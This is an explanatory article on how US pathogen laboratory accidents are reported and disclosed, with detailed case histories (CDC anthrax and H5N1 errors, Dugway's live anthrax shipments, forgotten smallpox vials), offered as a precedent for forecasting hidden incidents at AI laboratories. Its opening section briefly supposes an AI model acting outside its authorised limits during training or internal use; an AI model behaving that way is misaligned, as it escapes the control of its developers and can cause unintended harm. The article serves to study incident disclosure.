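# Unreported biosafety laboratory accidents as a precedent for hidden incidents at AI laboratories

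## How laboratory accidents are meant to be reported

Biosafety is the practice of protecting laboratory workers and the public from the dangerous microbes and toxins being studied. It sometimes fails, as when a researcher pricks a finger or a culture that should be dead turns out to be alive. Current federal rules require many US laboratories to report such accidents to a government agency, but not to the public. Many accidents have come to light months or years later, some only because a journalist requested government records under the federal Freedom of Information Act or a state equivalent.

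That history now interests forecasters who put probabilities on AI laboratory incidents, events in which a developer's model, in training, testing or internal use, acts outside its authorised limits or causes unintended harm. Whoever resolves a forecasting question about such an event, by ruling that the answer is yes or no, has only public evidence to go on. If a company keeps an incident secret, the question resolves as though nothing had happened. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how often incidents occur and also how often, and how soon, outsiders learn of them. Pathogen laboratories have a record of disclosure that goes back decades, much longer than that of AI companies.

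*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal duty for AI companies to report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours of discovery, modelled partly on the American rules for pathogen laboratories. Ortega compared the two fields because an escaped pathogen or a dangerous AI system could, in the worst case, kill thousands of people within months. But equally severe hazards can be discovered in quite different ways. The proposal also covers only AI systems already released to the public, so it would miss most incidents inside a laboratory.

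### Containment levels and select agents

Laboratories contain microbes through building design, safety equipment and working habits, and American practice groups these measures into four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-1 is for organisms that rarely harm healthy adults, and an ordinary teaching laboratory is typical. BSL-2 is for agents such as salmonella, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for any work likely to release droplets into the air. BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis bacteria, and adds controlled airflow and restricted entry. BSL-4 is for microbes such as Ebola virus, and staff commonly wear air-supplied suits. A separate scale of risk groups, also numbered 1 to 4, grades the microbes themselves.

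US law lists some pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and the plant toxin ricin, as select agents because they pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Only registered laboratories may keep them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which registers and inspects these laboratories and receives their accident reports. Select agent status does not depend on containment level. For example, most work on live tuberculosis cultures calls for BSL-3, but the tuberculosis bacterium is not a select agent.

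### Theft, loss and release

A laboratory must contact the Federal Select Agent Program immediately when it discovers the theft, loss or release of a select agent. Loss means a failure to account for the material. The program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page defines release as an occupational exposure or an escape from the primary containment barriers, such as the ventilated cabinet in which staff open a culture.

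*Notification of theft, loss, or release*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the rules for animal pathogens (text as of February 2026). The laboratory reports by telephone, fax or email the name and quantity of the agent, the place, time and duration of the release, and the number of people it may have exposed. A completed Form 3 must follow within seven calendar days. A laboratory must report a missing vial even if it finds it the next morning. The CDC's rule for human pathogens works the same way. For plant pathogens, the Code counts only an escape from the containment barriers as a release, presumably because these pathogens do not infect laboratory workers.

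A laboratory must give notice immediately and submit the form within seven days, both counted from when it discovers the accident. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* confirms this for the form. A laboratory that takes four months to notice an accident can therefore still meet both deadlines.

A report must pass through the institution before it reaches FSAP. At Oklahoma State University, the lead scientist calls the research compliance office, and a designated official there notifies the CDC. The official also notifies the police of a theft or loss, or the health authorities of a release. Under the APHIS/CDC guidance, hospitals and diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample must also report its theft, loss or release, so some reports come from places that FSAP never registered.

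Form 3 also distinguishes exposure, in which a person may have taken in the agent, from infection, in which the agent has established itself in the body. The instructions for the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)* describe one block for potential exposures and another for laboratory-acquired infections. Seven days can be too short to tell whether an exposure has caused an infection, and the second block allows the answer "Not currently known".

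A release also differs from an unauthorised transfer. A laboratory needs FSAP's approval, on a separate Form 2, before it sends a select agent to another laboratory. If it posts live bacteria believing they are dead, it has made an unauthorised transfer even if the parcel arrives intact. The event becomes a release only if the tube leaks or someone handles the contents without protection. A near miss is an event that could have led to exposure or escape but did not. If a flask breaks inside a working cabinet and nobody comes into contact with the contents, the event is a near miss, not a release.

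### The NIH Guidelines, and the laboratories outside both schemes

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, runs a second reporting scheme. Its Guidelines cover recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules, meaning DNA or RNA that someone has spliced together or built. Institutions that take NIH money must follow the Guidelines as a condition of the grant.

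According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, institutions have thirty days to report "significant" problems, violations, accidents and illnesses. They must immediately report any overt exposure at BSL-2 and even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. Institutions have some discretion over what counts as significant. Ohio State University's *Reporting Responsibilities*, for example, includes punctures from needles that hold agents of risk group 2 or 3.

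NIH does not publish these reports as they arrive. NIH (2026) describes them as available on request under the Freedom of Information Act. Since June 2025, institutions have also had to post the minutes of their biosafety committees online, and these may mention an accident if the committee discussed it.

A laboratory falls outside both schemes if it holds no select agents and either takes no NIH money or does no recombinant work. Examples include a company that studies ordinary tuberculosis bacteria with its investors' money and an NIH-funded university group that works only on unmodified salmonella.

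### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research, which was due to take effect on 6 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They took more than fourteen months. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

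Despite the order's title, the new policy creates no duty to report accidents. It governs which research the government will fund, barring federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. Borderline proposals go to an independent review body. The policy's 24-hour deadline applies to scientists who realise that a project may have strayed into the forbidden category, not to accidents such as a pricked finger. The order had also called for a public source of information on such research programmes, but not on accidents.

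The policy leaves the select agent regulations unchanged. It strongly encourages institutions without federal funds to adopt equivalent oversight, but according to a footnote, stopping the research everywhere would require a statute. Funding agencies have 120 days from the policy's date, until mid-November 2026, to issue their guidance.

NIH's own rules could change far more. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August and open for comments until 19 October, proposes a policy to replace the Guidelines. The draft would extend the rules from recombinant work to nearly all laboratory research with agents that can harm human health, at any institution that receives NIH money, regardless of who funds the project. An institution would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. Serious incidents would include any suspected laboratory-acquired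 infection and any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4. High-containment laboratories would therefore have to report some near misses, including certain equipment failures in which the backup system worked. Laboratories could report other near misses voluntarily and confidentially to a new data centre.

The larger change is that institutions would post every incident report on their own websites, including reports of lesser incidents that need not go to NIH, and keep them there for at least five years. NIH would publish a yearly summary. In its June slides, NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the fall of 2026. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so spring 2027 is about the earliest date. Until then, the existing Guidelines apply.

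### Four dates, three lags

An invented case shows how the public learns, or does not learn, of a laboratory accident. On 2 March, a researcher at an NIH-funded university is injecting mice in a BSL-3 room with a genetically modified strain of *Francisella tularensis*, a select agent that causes tularaemia. The needle slips and touches her finger. She sees no hole in the glove and carries on. Some days later she develops a fever, which a clinic mistakes for flu. On 12 March a blood culture identifies the bacterium, and she remembers the needle. The university's biosafety officer telephones FSAP and NIH the next day. On 13 November a newspaper prints the story, having obtained the incident report through a records request.

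The accident has four dates: occurrence, recognition, report to an authority, and publication. Between them lie three lags.

- The detection lag runs from the accident to the moment someone recognises it, here 10 days.
- The reporting lag runs from recognition to the report to the responsible authority, here 1 day.
- The publication lag runs from that report to the first public account from which a reader can identify the event, here 245 days.

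Together they make up the disclosure lag of 256 days. They add up this way only when the report comes before publication. If a colleague had told the newspaper on 12 March and the story had run that evening, before the report, the disclosure lag would have been ten days.

Federal deadlines limit only the reporting lag. Laboratories cannot report accidents they have not noticed, and no rule currently limits the publication lag. The NIH draft would require an institution to post its final report within thirty days of NIH's final response, but NIH would only have to respond "in a timely manner", so there would still be no fixed deadline for publication.

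The draft form from NIH (2026) has fields for the dates of the incident and the report, but not for the date the laboratory recognized the incident. Unless the written narrative gives that date, a reader could not tell whether the laboratory was slow to notice the incident or slow to report it. FSAP's Form 3 is better for losses because it has fields for how long the material was missing and when the laboratory last checked its inventory.

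### Accidents that never arrive

A record's undercount consists of the accidents missing from it, and an accident can go missing in three ways. First, nobody may detect it. In the invented tularaemia case, the clinic might have prescribed an antibiotic that happened to work without taking a blood culture, and the researcher would have remembered a bad week of flu. Second, someone may know about the accident and not report it. The researcher might have seen blood, washed her hands and said nothing, or told a supervisor who did nothing further. The CDC influenza accident of 2014 went unreported in this way for several weeks. Third, the laboratory may report the accident and the authority may keep the report private. The invented case became public because a newspaper asked about it. Otherwise, the needlestick would have appeared only in FSAP's yearly total, where readers could not have identified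 it.

These losses call for different remedies, because more generous disclosure laws would not reveal an infection that everyone mistook for flu. The undercount also depends on which record is used, since an accident in FSAP's files may be missing from both NIH's files and the newspapers. When a laboratory recognises a BSL-3 needlestick, whether it must report the accident depends on what was in the syringe and who funds the institution.

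| Contents of the syringe, and place | FSAP | NIH Guidelines, now in force | NIH draft of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified *F. tularensis*, NIH-funded university | Immediate notice, Form 3 in seven days | Immediate notice | Notice within 24 hours |
| Unmodified *F. tularensis*, same university | Immediate notice, Form 3 in seven days | No duty | Notice within 24 hours |
| Modified tuberculosis bacteria, same university | No duty | Immediate notice | Notice within 24 hours |
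| Unmodified tuberculosis bacteria, same university | No duty | No duty | Notice within 24 hours |
| Unmodified *F. tularensis*, privately funded company | Immediate notice, Form 3 in seven days | No duty | No duty |
| Unmodified tuberculosis bacteria, privately funded company | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The draft would close the reporting gap at the university but not at the company, which it would only invite to comply voluntarily. If the company's researcher fell ill, her doctor would report a case of tuberculosis to the local health department. Neither FSAP nor NIH would have a record that she caught it from a needle in a laboratory.

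## Accidents found late or by luck: the CDC anthrax case

Even an honest laboratory cannot report an accident that nobody has noticed. Three errors at American government laboratories came to light in 2014 and 2015 after going unnoticed for a week, about a decade and more than forty years.

### The stuck autoclave door

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify anthrax bacteria. The method, a form of mass spectrometry, identifies a species by its proteins. The instruments were in BSL-2 laboratories, so staff first had to kill the bacteria in a BSL-3 room and make sure they were dead. CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, published on 11 July 2014, describes the events day by day.

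On 2 June the laboratory's supervisor asked for help from a CDC colleague who had used the method on *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. The colleague's team soaked the bacteria in formic acid for ten minutes, added a solvent, and spread a little of the extract on a plate of growth medium. If no colonies appeared within 48 hours, they treated the extract as sterile. This worked for *Brucella*, but anthrax bacteria, unlike *Brucella*, form dormant spores that can survive chemicals that kill growing cells. At least two published papers had called for filtering anthrax extracts to remove spores, and one had concluded that the formic acid method did not sterilise them. CDC (2014) found that neither the supervisor nor the scientist who did the work knew this literature well enough.

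On 5 June the scientist prepared extracts from eight select agents, including anthrax. A second scientist wondered whether filtering would change the instrument's readings, so they filtered half of each extract and made 16 plates. They read the plates after 24 hours instead of 48, because of what the first scientist had understood from a telephone call with the *Brucella* team, and saw no growth. Between 6 and 12 June the first scientist took extracts to BSL-2 laboratories, where people handled them without the protection that live anthrax requires.

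The scientist had also meant to sterilise the plates in an autoclave, a pressurised steam chamber, and throw them away, but had trouble opening its door, so the plates went back into the incubator for another week. On 13 June the second scientist took them out for disposal and saw colonies on the plate of unfiltered anthrax extract. CDC wrote that if the plates had gone into the autoclave on schedule, "the event would not have been discovered". Even the full 48 hours of incubation might not have been enough for colonies to appear, because the treatment had damaged the bacteria and traces of the chemicals on the plate could have slowed their growth.

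The colonies did not prove that anyone had handled live anthrax, because the material on the plates had been in the chemicals for ten minutes, while the extracts that left the BSL-3 room had been in them for 24 hours. In later experiments, the 24-hour treatment killed all the growing cells and nearly all the spores, with four colonies growing from 50,000 spores. Nobody fell ill, and CDC judged it extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that staff had come into contact with live bacteria.

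### Thirteen days to the first announcement

Staff immediately reported the growth to CDC's safety office and to FSAP. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture, CDC's partner in FSAP, carried out the outside investigation. On 19 June CDC announced that it was monitoring about 75 staff or giving them antibiotics (*CDC Lab Determines Possible Staff Exposure to Anthrax*, Infection Control Today, 2014). The detection lag was seven days, counted from 6 June, when the extracts first left the BSL-3 room. The reporting lag was almost zero, and the publication lag was six days.

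CDC's director told Congress on 16 July that the agency had eventually recommended antibiotics for 81 people, then decided on 30 June that only about half of them could have had any contact with the bacteria (Frieden, in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*). Some CDC scientists who worked near the affected rooms first learned of the accident when they saw colleagues closing and decontaminating the rooms.

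CDC's first announcement said only that staff had found the colonies when they gathered the plates for disposal. It did not mention the autoclave, so for three weeks the public could not have known that luck had exposed the accident. In CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*, Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist at the University of Chicago, said the discovery suggested that the laboratory was monitoring its samples. That was a fair reading of the statement, but the laboratory had finished its check a week before the discovery and had passed the samples.

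CDC's fuller account in July also had gaps. Begley and Morgan (2014), in *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*, reported that the second investigation found lapses beyond those CDC described, including expired disinfectants and keys left in supposedly locked refrigerators that held anthrax.

### Four other errors at CDC

In the same report, CDC listed four similar incidents from the previous ten years. In 2006, the laboratory behind the 2014 accident sent vials of anthrax DNA to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and to a private laboratory, believing that it had killed any bacteria in them. Livermore tested its vials on receipt and found live anthrax. Also in 2006, another CDC laboratory shipped DNA preparations that contained live *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. CDC did not give the dates needed to calculate how long either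 mistake went undetected, and in the botulinum case it did not say who found the bacteria.

The third error went unnoticed for much longer, up to eight years. As early as 2001, CDC had shipped other laboratories what it believed was a weakened vaccine strain of *Brucella*, which is not a select agent. In 2009, newly available tests showed that it was a different strain that is a select agent. For much of that time, the laboratories may have had no way to detect the mistake. The fourth incident was the influenza contamination of 2014. It happened in March, and the laboratory that received the culture discovered it in May.

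After the 2006 anthrax shipment, the laboratory added quality checks and required the principal investigator's signature before any DNA from select agents left the building. In 2014 it was preparing proteins instead. The scientist knew that staff filtered all anthrax DNA before it left the BSL-3 room, but assumed that protein extracts did not need filtering because the *Brucella* team had not filtered theirs.

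### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced killed anthrax spores for people developing detectors and other defences against biological weapons. It killed them with gamma radiation, which leaves the spores' structure intact so that detectors can still pick them up. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway made 86 lots between 2004 and 2015. It tested each lot for live spores, found none and issued a "death certificate".

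On 22 May 2015 a private company told CDC that its sample from Dugway contained live spores. Hassell (2015), in *Opening Statement*, told Congress on behalf of the Defense Department that the company was competing for a contract to supply new detection systems and had decided to test the sample before using it. The Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016) described the company as a commercial laboratory in Maryland. Material certified as dead was exempt from the select agent rules, so safety depended on Dugway's own test unless a recipient chose to repeat it.

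Dugway could retest only the 33 of its 86 lots that it still had. Using a new CDC procedure, it found live spores in 17 of those lots, some of which it had irradiated as much as ten years earlier. Congress's audit office, GAO, later put the total at 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors worldwide. More than half of the laboratories that Hassell had counted by July 2015 had received the material second-hand, from one of Dugway's customers.

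Live spores went undetected partly because laboratories tested only a sample of each lot. A viability test uses up whatever it tests, so a laboratory that tested a whole lot to be certain it contained no live spores would have nothing left to ship. A smaller sample can easily miss a few survivors. If ten live spores are scattered at random through a lot and the laboratory tests 5 per cent of it, the probability that the sample contains none of them is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. A laboratory acting in good faith would therefore certify this lot as dead more often than not. The U.S. Army also could not rule out that some spores repair radiation damage over time. If they do, even a large sample tested soon after irradiation might have shown no live spores.

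Dugway also missed warnings. *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), the transcript of a July 2015 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, describes a research facility that received anthrax from Dugway in April 2007, tested it and found live spores. Federal investigators established that Dugway's own test had detected live spores before shipment and that Dugway had ignored the result, and they sent a letter of violation. In other production runs, Dugway noticed growth and simply irradiated the material again. Daniel Sosin, who led CDC's response, told the committee that this should have shown Dugway that its method left too small a margin of safety.

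In June 2014, CDC announced its own anthrax accident, which gave the Defense Department another reason to have its laboratories recheck how they killed anthrax. Hassell conceded at the hearing that the department had not told them to do so. Inspectors were also unlikely to spot the problem. They visited every two or three years, usually by appointment, and reviewed written procedures and the state of the building but, according to the U.S. Army, not production protocols.

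### Smallpox in a cold room

On 1 July 2014, less than three weeks after the anthrax discovery in Atlanta, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) researcher found six vials labelled "variola", the smallpox virus, on NIH's campus in Bethesda, Maryland. FDA had laboratories there, and the researcher found the vials during the clean-up and inventory before those laboratories moved (FDA, 2016). The vials were among 327 in 12 boxes in the corner of a walk-in cold room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). FDA thought someone had probably put them there between 1946 and 1964.

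Tests confirmed that the virus was smallpox, according to a slide presentation by the chair of NIH's review panel (Bernard, in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*). Until then, experts had believed that the virus remained in only two high-security stores, one in the United States and one in Russia.

NIH notified the regulator on the day of the discovery, according to a CDC statement in Infection Control Today. CDC told the public a week later, on 8 July, as The Washington Times (2014) reported. Almost all of the delay in disclosure was therefore delay in detection, but its length depends on when the accident began. Whoever stored the vials in the 1950s presumably did so as part of ordinary work. The failure came later, at the latest in 1972, when FDA took over the laboratory from NIH. Counting from that year, the vials went unnoticed for 42 years. RAPS (2014), a publication for regulatory professionals,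 noted that evidently nobody had ever properly inventoried the storage rooms.

Staff can notice that a vial is missing only if someone has recorded it. NIH's panel never established who had brought the smallpox there, according to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* quoted the panel's finding that neither agency had made any one person fully responsible for the room and its contents.

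### Concealment, ignorance and the cases nobody found

The table shows who made each discovery and why they were looking. It leaves out the influenza case.

| Error | Time unnoticed | Who found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC anthrax extracts, 2014 | 7 days | A CDC scientist | Chance: the autoclave door had stuck |
| CDC anthrax DNA, 2006 | Not stated | Lawrence Livermore | A test on receipt |
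| CDC botulinum DNA, 2006 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CDC *Brucella*, from 2001 | Up to 8 years | Not stated | New test methods |
| Dugway anthrax, 2007 | Not stated | A research facility | A test by the recipient |
| Dugway anthrax, 2004–2015 | Up to about 10 years | A private company | Its own decision to test |
| Smallpox vials at NIH | At least 42 years | An FDA researcher | Chance: the laboratory was moving |

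As far as the sources show, no routine check at the laboratory responsible exposed any of these errors in time. This list can't show how often such checks fail, because it leaves out the accidents they prevented. Dugway's tests did stop several contaminated runs from leaving.

Most of these cases involve ignorance rather than concealment, which made them harder for an outsider to discover. When an accident is concealed, someone knows about it and can talk to a journalist or leave documents that a records request would uncover. On 12 June 2014, a request for CDC's anthrax records would have produced 16 clean readings from the sterility plates. No one in the laboratory could have reported the error, because everyone there believed the samples were dead. Only another test, or a search of the cold room in the smallpox case, could have exposed the error.

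Dugway is harder to classify. In July 2015 Hassell told the House committee that the department's first review had found no wilful disregard of the rules. By December the U.S. Army had evidence that some staff had manipulated death certificates and that managers had played down earlier mishaps in reports to their superiors. But the investigators could not show that any individual was directly responsible for the live shipments, and the Army did not find that anyone had known how much live anthrax Dugway was shipping.

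When an accident is found by chance, similar accidents may have gone undetected. The stuck door in Atlanta was unrelated to the live spores on the plate. If it had opened, the scientist would have carried the same extracts to the same benches, and no record would have shown that anything had gone wrong. Nobody knows how often this has happened elsewhere. The number could be zero, but it can't be estimated from one lucky discovery because nobody knows how likely such accidents are to be found by chance.

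Deliberate searches provide firmer evidence, and their results were mixed. When Dugway retested its stock of supposedly killed anthrax, about half the lots contained live spores. FDA searched its other storage areas after the smallpox discovery and reported further, less serious problems that September. Three other Defense Department laboratories retested 63 batches of their killed anthrax and found no live spores. *Review of Department of Defense Anthrax Shipments* (Sosin, 2015) reports that CDC found no similar problem at six other institutions that produced such material. The searches therefore uncovered errors that had gone undetected, but at least for killed anthrax, these seem to have been concentrated at Dugway.

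Searches like these also raise the number of known accidents, even when safety has not declined. Frieden told Congress in 2014 that future reports of problems could be a sign of better monitoring.

Accidents that stay undetected are probably milder than average, since a death from anthrax would prompt questions about where the victim worked. Sosin noted that no laboratory researcher working with Dugway's samples had been diagnosed with anthrax since 2004. But a diagnosis depends on a doctor suspecting the disease. Michael Burgess, a congressman and physician, pointed out at the hearing that early anthrax looks like an ordinary viral illness, and that emergency doctors near the affected laboratories had no reason to test for it because laboratory staff believed the spores were dead.

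## Accidents known inside and not reported: the CDC influenza case

After someone notices an accident, the news usually passes through several people before it reaches the regulator, and any of them can delay it. In 2014 a CDC influenza laboratory learned that it had mistakenly sent a dangerous bird flu virus to another laboratory. The news took 47 days to reach the regulator, which was a division of the CDC.

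### A rushed morning in January

According to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (15 August 2014), the laboratory received an H9N2 virus from Hong Kong and two H5N1 viruses from Vietnam in mid-January 2014. H9N2 usually causes only mild disease in poultry, but the H5N1 strains were deadly to poultry and could be very dangerous to people. H5N1 of this kind is a select agent.

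On 17 January one scientist started cell cultures of all three viruses in the same BSL-3 suite. The scientist later described a procedure that takes at least 90 minutes, including half an hour to disinfect the cabinet between the H9N2 and the H5N1. Freezer and exit records show that the scientist left the suite only 51 minutes after last visiting the freezer, and that time included a compulsory shower. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting.

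Some H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture. CDC could not establish how, because the scientist had kept no notes and, almost six months later, could not remember the details of that morning.

The Department of Agriculture's Southeast Poultry Research Laboratory in Athens, Georgia, wanted H9N2 for a vaccine study, and CDC shipped it a sample on 12 March. Chickens given the virus died in a way that was inconsistent with H9N2. The poultry laboratory analysed the sample, found H5N1 and told CDC on 23 May.

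CDC had missed earlier chances to find the mistake. The team checked that its cultures contained the intended strain, but did not routinely check for others. It also used the contaminated culture to raise antibodies in two ferrets. H5N1 typically makes ferrets ill, but these two stayed well. They had received the first-generation culture, which contained very little H5N1. The second-generation culture, which went to Georgia, gave an H5N1 signal 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong.

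The detection lag was 126 days, counted from the most likely date of the contamination. CDC's *Timeline for Influenza H5N1 Incident*, written during the investigation, begins with the shipment in March, which would give a lag of 72 days. The poultry laboratory must have recognised the H5N1 before it contacted CDC, perhaps only by hours, so 126 days is a maximum and the 47 days that followed are a minimum.

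### Where the report stopped

| Date in 2014 | Who learned of the contamination | Days since the previous step | What held the report up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May | Head of the laboratory team | – | Believed that no release had occurred |
| 23 June | Branch chief | 31 | Concentrated on finding and securing the virus |
| 2 July | Division director | 9 | Wanted more information, then a meeting |
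| 9 July | CDC's select agent official, the regulator and CDC's leadership | 7 | Nothing: the official reported at once |
| 11 July | The public | 2 | – |

The team lead confirmed the contamination with a genetic test on the day the call came from Georgia. According to CDC, the lead first thought that the mistake had wasted a colleague's resources. When the lead later considered the select agent rules, it seemed to the lead that no release had occurred, because both laboratories had handled the virus at the containment level that H5N1 requires.

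The lead had a reasonable case on the definition of a release. But CDC had sent a select agent to another institution without approval and had moved the virus into CDC rooms not registered for select agents. CDC's investigators concluded that the lead should have immediately told the agency's responsible official, who deals with the regulator. They also acknowledged that the Federal Select Agent Program's guidance did not list unauthorised transfers among the releases that laboratories must report.

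The poultry laboratory gave the lead no reason to reconsider. Its staff did not discuss select agent reporting in their emails with CDC, and they did not indicate that they planned to report the event themselves, although their parent department helps run the Federal Select Agent Program. For a month, people at two government laboratories knew that a select agent had been sent without approval, and apparently neither laboratory told the regulator.

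A second CDC team was still using the contaminated stock. It had been testing the supposed H9N2 against antiviral drugs since February and had grown more of it for experiments in mice. Nobody warned this team in May. On 23 June the second team's leader, worried that their own team had made an error, emailed the first team to say that the virus was giving odd results and to ask for the cultures to be sequenced. The first team's lead telephoned the branch chief the same day. CDC does not say that the email prompted the call, but it probably did.

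The second team also worked in high containment, and CDC knows of no one who was exposed. That was partly luck, since the team did not know what it was handling. The first team had also planned to send the contaminated virus to St. Jude Children's Research Hospital but never did. CDC could find no record that anyone had destroyed the material.

The branch chief responded quickly to the physical danger, contacting every team in the branch. By the end of 23 June, staff had destroyed all the contaminated stock or locked it in freezers approved for select agents. The chief did not think about the reporting rules at first, and did not discuss the event with the team lead again until 2 July, the first day both were in the office.

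The division director also heard on 2 July, but decided there was not yet enough information to judge whether the division had to report. After the Independence Day weekend, the director informed the division's select agent specialist on 7 July and met everyone involved on 8 July, the first day they were all free. They agreed to report, and on 9 July they told the poultry laboratory and then CDC's responsible official, who notified the regulator immediately.

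CDC told the public two days later. The Scientist's *CDC Halts Hazardous Biomaterial Transfers* dates the announcement to 11 July, when CDC also released its report on the anthrax accident. According to Medical Xpress (2014), the agency had learned of the influenza mix-up while finishing that report. It could hardly have published a full account of one accident while keeping quiet about another, so the two-day publication lag may be a poor guide to how quickly it would have disclosed the mix-up had no such report been due. The whole disclosure lag was 175 days.

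### Poor judgement or unclear rules?

CDC attributed the late report mainly to poor professional judgement by people who knew of the contamination and to insufficient or ambiguous reporting requirements. The dates allow a rough test of how much of the delay each reason explains.

The first 31 days look mainly like poor judgement. One email in May would have been enough to warn the second team, and it should have been obvious even without a regulation that colleagues growing a virus need to know it contains a more dangerous one. CDC's investigators similarly wrote that the lead should have told the branch chief immediately even if no select agent had been involved.

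Unclear rules explain more of the remaining 16 days. By then the virus was secure, and the managers' main task was to decide whether they had to report. CDC's flow charts for notifying management covered only possible exposures, injuries and illnesses. The influenza division's own chart, finished on 7 May, 16 days before the call from Georgia, had the same gap. The team lead had completed the required select agent training, which used practice scenarios to test whether staff knew when to report, but none of the scenarios resembled this accident.

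That split attributes about two-thirds of the reporting lag to judgement, which probably understates how much a clear rule could have helped. If the chart had included an instruction to call the responsible official whenever a select agent turned up in the wrong shipment, the team lead might well have called on 23 May. The team lead, the branch chief and the poultry laboratory all dealt with the scientific problem and overlooked the regulatory one, so the training and the rules were probably at fault as well as the people. Poor judgement still explains most of the delay, but the rules would have been easier to fix.

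CDC's investigators found no sign that the delay was deliberate, though they said so explicitly only about the team lead. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University said the finding "strains credulity", according to The Western Producer's *Sloppy science blamed for U.S. bird flu scare*.

There is some evidence for his suspicion, but on balance confusion is more likely than concealment. The lead told the branch chief only after another team had asked for a test that would have revealed the contamination anyway. But the poultry laboratory knew everything from the start and could have spoken at any time, so a cover-up was unlikely to work. CDC was also investigating itself, so its conclusion needs outside support, and it has a little. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture reached many of the same findings, including that staff did not know the reporting rules, according to a CDC statement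 (2014). Michael Osterholm, director of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, called CDC's investigation thorough in an article archived by News Sniffer.

### Longer silences at two universities

The influenza team could at least argue that nobody had been exposed, but two American universities were slow to report accidents in which researchers had fallen ill.

At Texas A&M University, a researcher caught brucellosis, a disease caused by *Brucella* bacteria, in February 2006 after helping to clean a chamber used to infect mice through the air. Doctors diagnosed the disease that April. The university did not tell CDC until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, had asked for its records. The delay of about a year was roughly eight times as long as in the influenza case.

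Unclear rules are a much weaker excuse for the university than for CDC. A laboratory worker with a diagnosed infection from a select agent has plainly had an occupational exposure, so there was little doubt that this was a release. The university also broke its silence only under outside pressure. Those facts make its silence look more deliberate than CDC's, although they don't show who at the university decided what, or why.

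Other institutions besides Texas A&M also missed required reports in those years. *Biosafety accidents on the rise* (Katsnelson, 2007) noted recent revelations about unreported accidents in Texas university laboratories and described an Associated Press count of more than 100 mishaps across the country since 2003. Laboratories had failed to file required reports for some of those mishaps.

Three Boston University researchers contracted tularaemia in 2004 while working with what they believed was a harmless vaccine strain. Two fell ill in May and the third in September. The university notified the health authorities in November, and the public found out in January 2005. The Boston Globe's headline on 20 January was "BU delayed reporting possibly lethal exposure".

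The Boston case involved all three lags. The researchers had good reason not to suspect their own cultures, so much of the delay before the autumn was a failure of detection. Once the university suspected laboratory infections, it was slow to report them, and about two more months passed between the report to the authorities and the first news stories. A headline about delayed reporting doesn't separate these stages, and a forecaster who attributed the whole delay to slow reporting would overstate how long the university knew.

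Boston University later published much smaller incidents in its *BU Incident Report Summary Q1 2021* (2021), which lists each one and whether it was reportable. In one, an incubator door came off its hinge and bruised a professor's collarbone. There was no biological exposure, and the university had no duty to report it. An institution can therefore publish far more than the law requires, even when the details are slightly embarrassing.

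### Two days for Ebola

CDC had another accident in December 2014, five months after it announced the influenza mix-up, and this time the news spread quickly. CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Ebola Virus* (2015) describes a study in a BSL-4 laboratory in which technicians took two mouth swabs a day from each infected guinea pig. One swab went into a fluid that kills the virus and the other into a fluid that keeps it alive. The tubes were the same size and both fluids were clear. Only the tubes for live virus had blue caps and printed labels, and the technicians had to remove the caps to insert the swabs.

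On 22 December a technician put the wrong set of tubes in the freezer. A colleague did not notice the printed labels on the other set, prepared those samples for transfer and processed them in a BSL-2 laboratory, where live Ebola virus should never be handled. The next day a scientist saw that the tubes in the freezer had no printed labels. The research group's leader and another technician then searched the laboratory waste, found the labelled tubes and confirmed the mistake.

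The scientists told CDC's leadership within an hour of the discovery, according to CDC's *Lab Safety Report on Ebola Virus Transfer*. The regulator received an initial notice the same day, 23 December, and CDC informed its employees and the news media on 24 December. CDC submitted the full Form 3 on 27 December, within the seven-day limit. The detection lag was one day, the reporting lag less than a day and the publication lag one day. The public learned of the accident two days after it happened, compared with 175 days in the influenza case.

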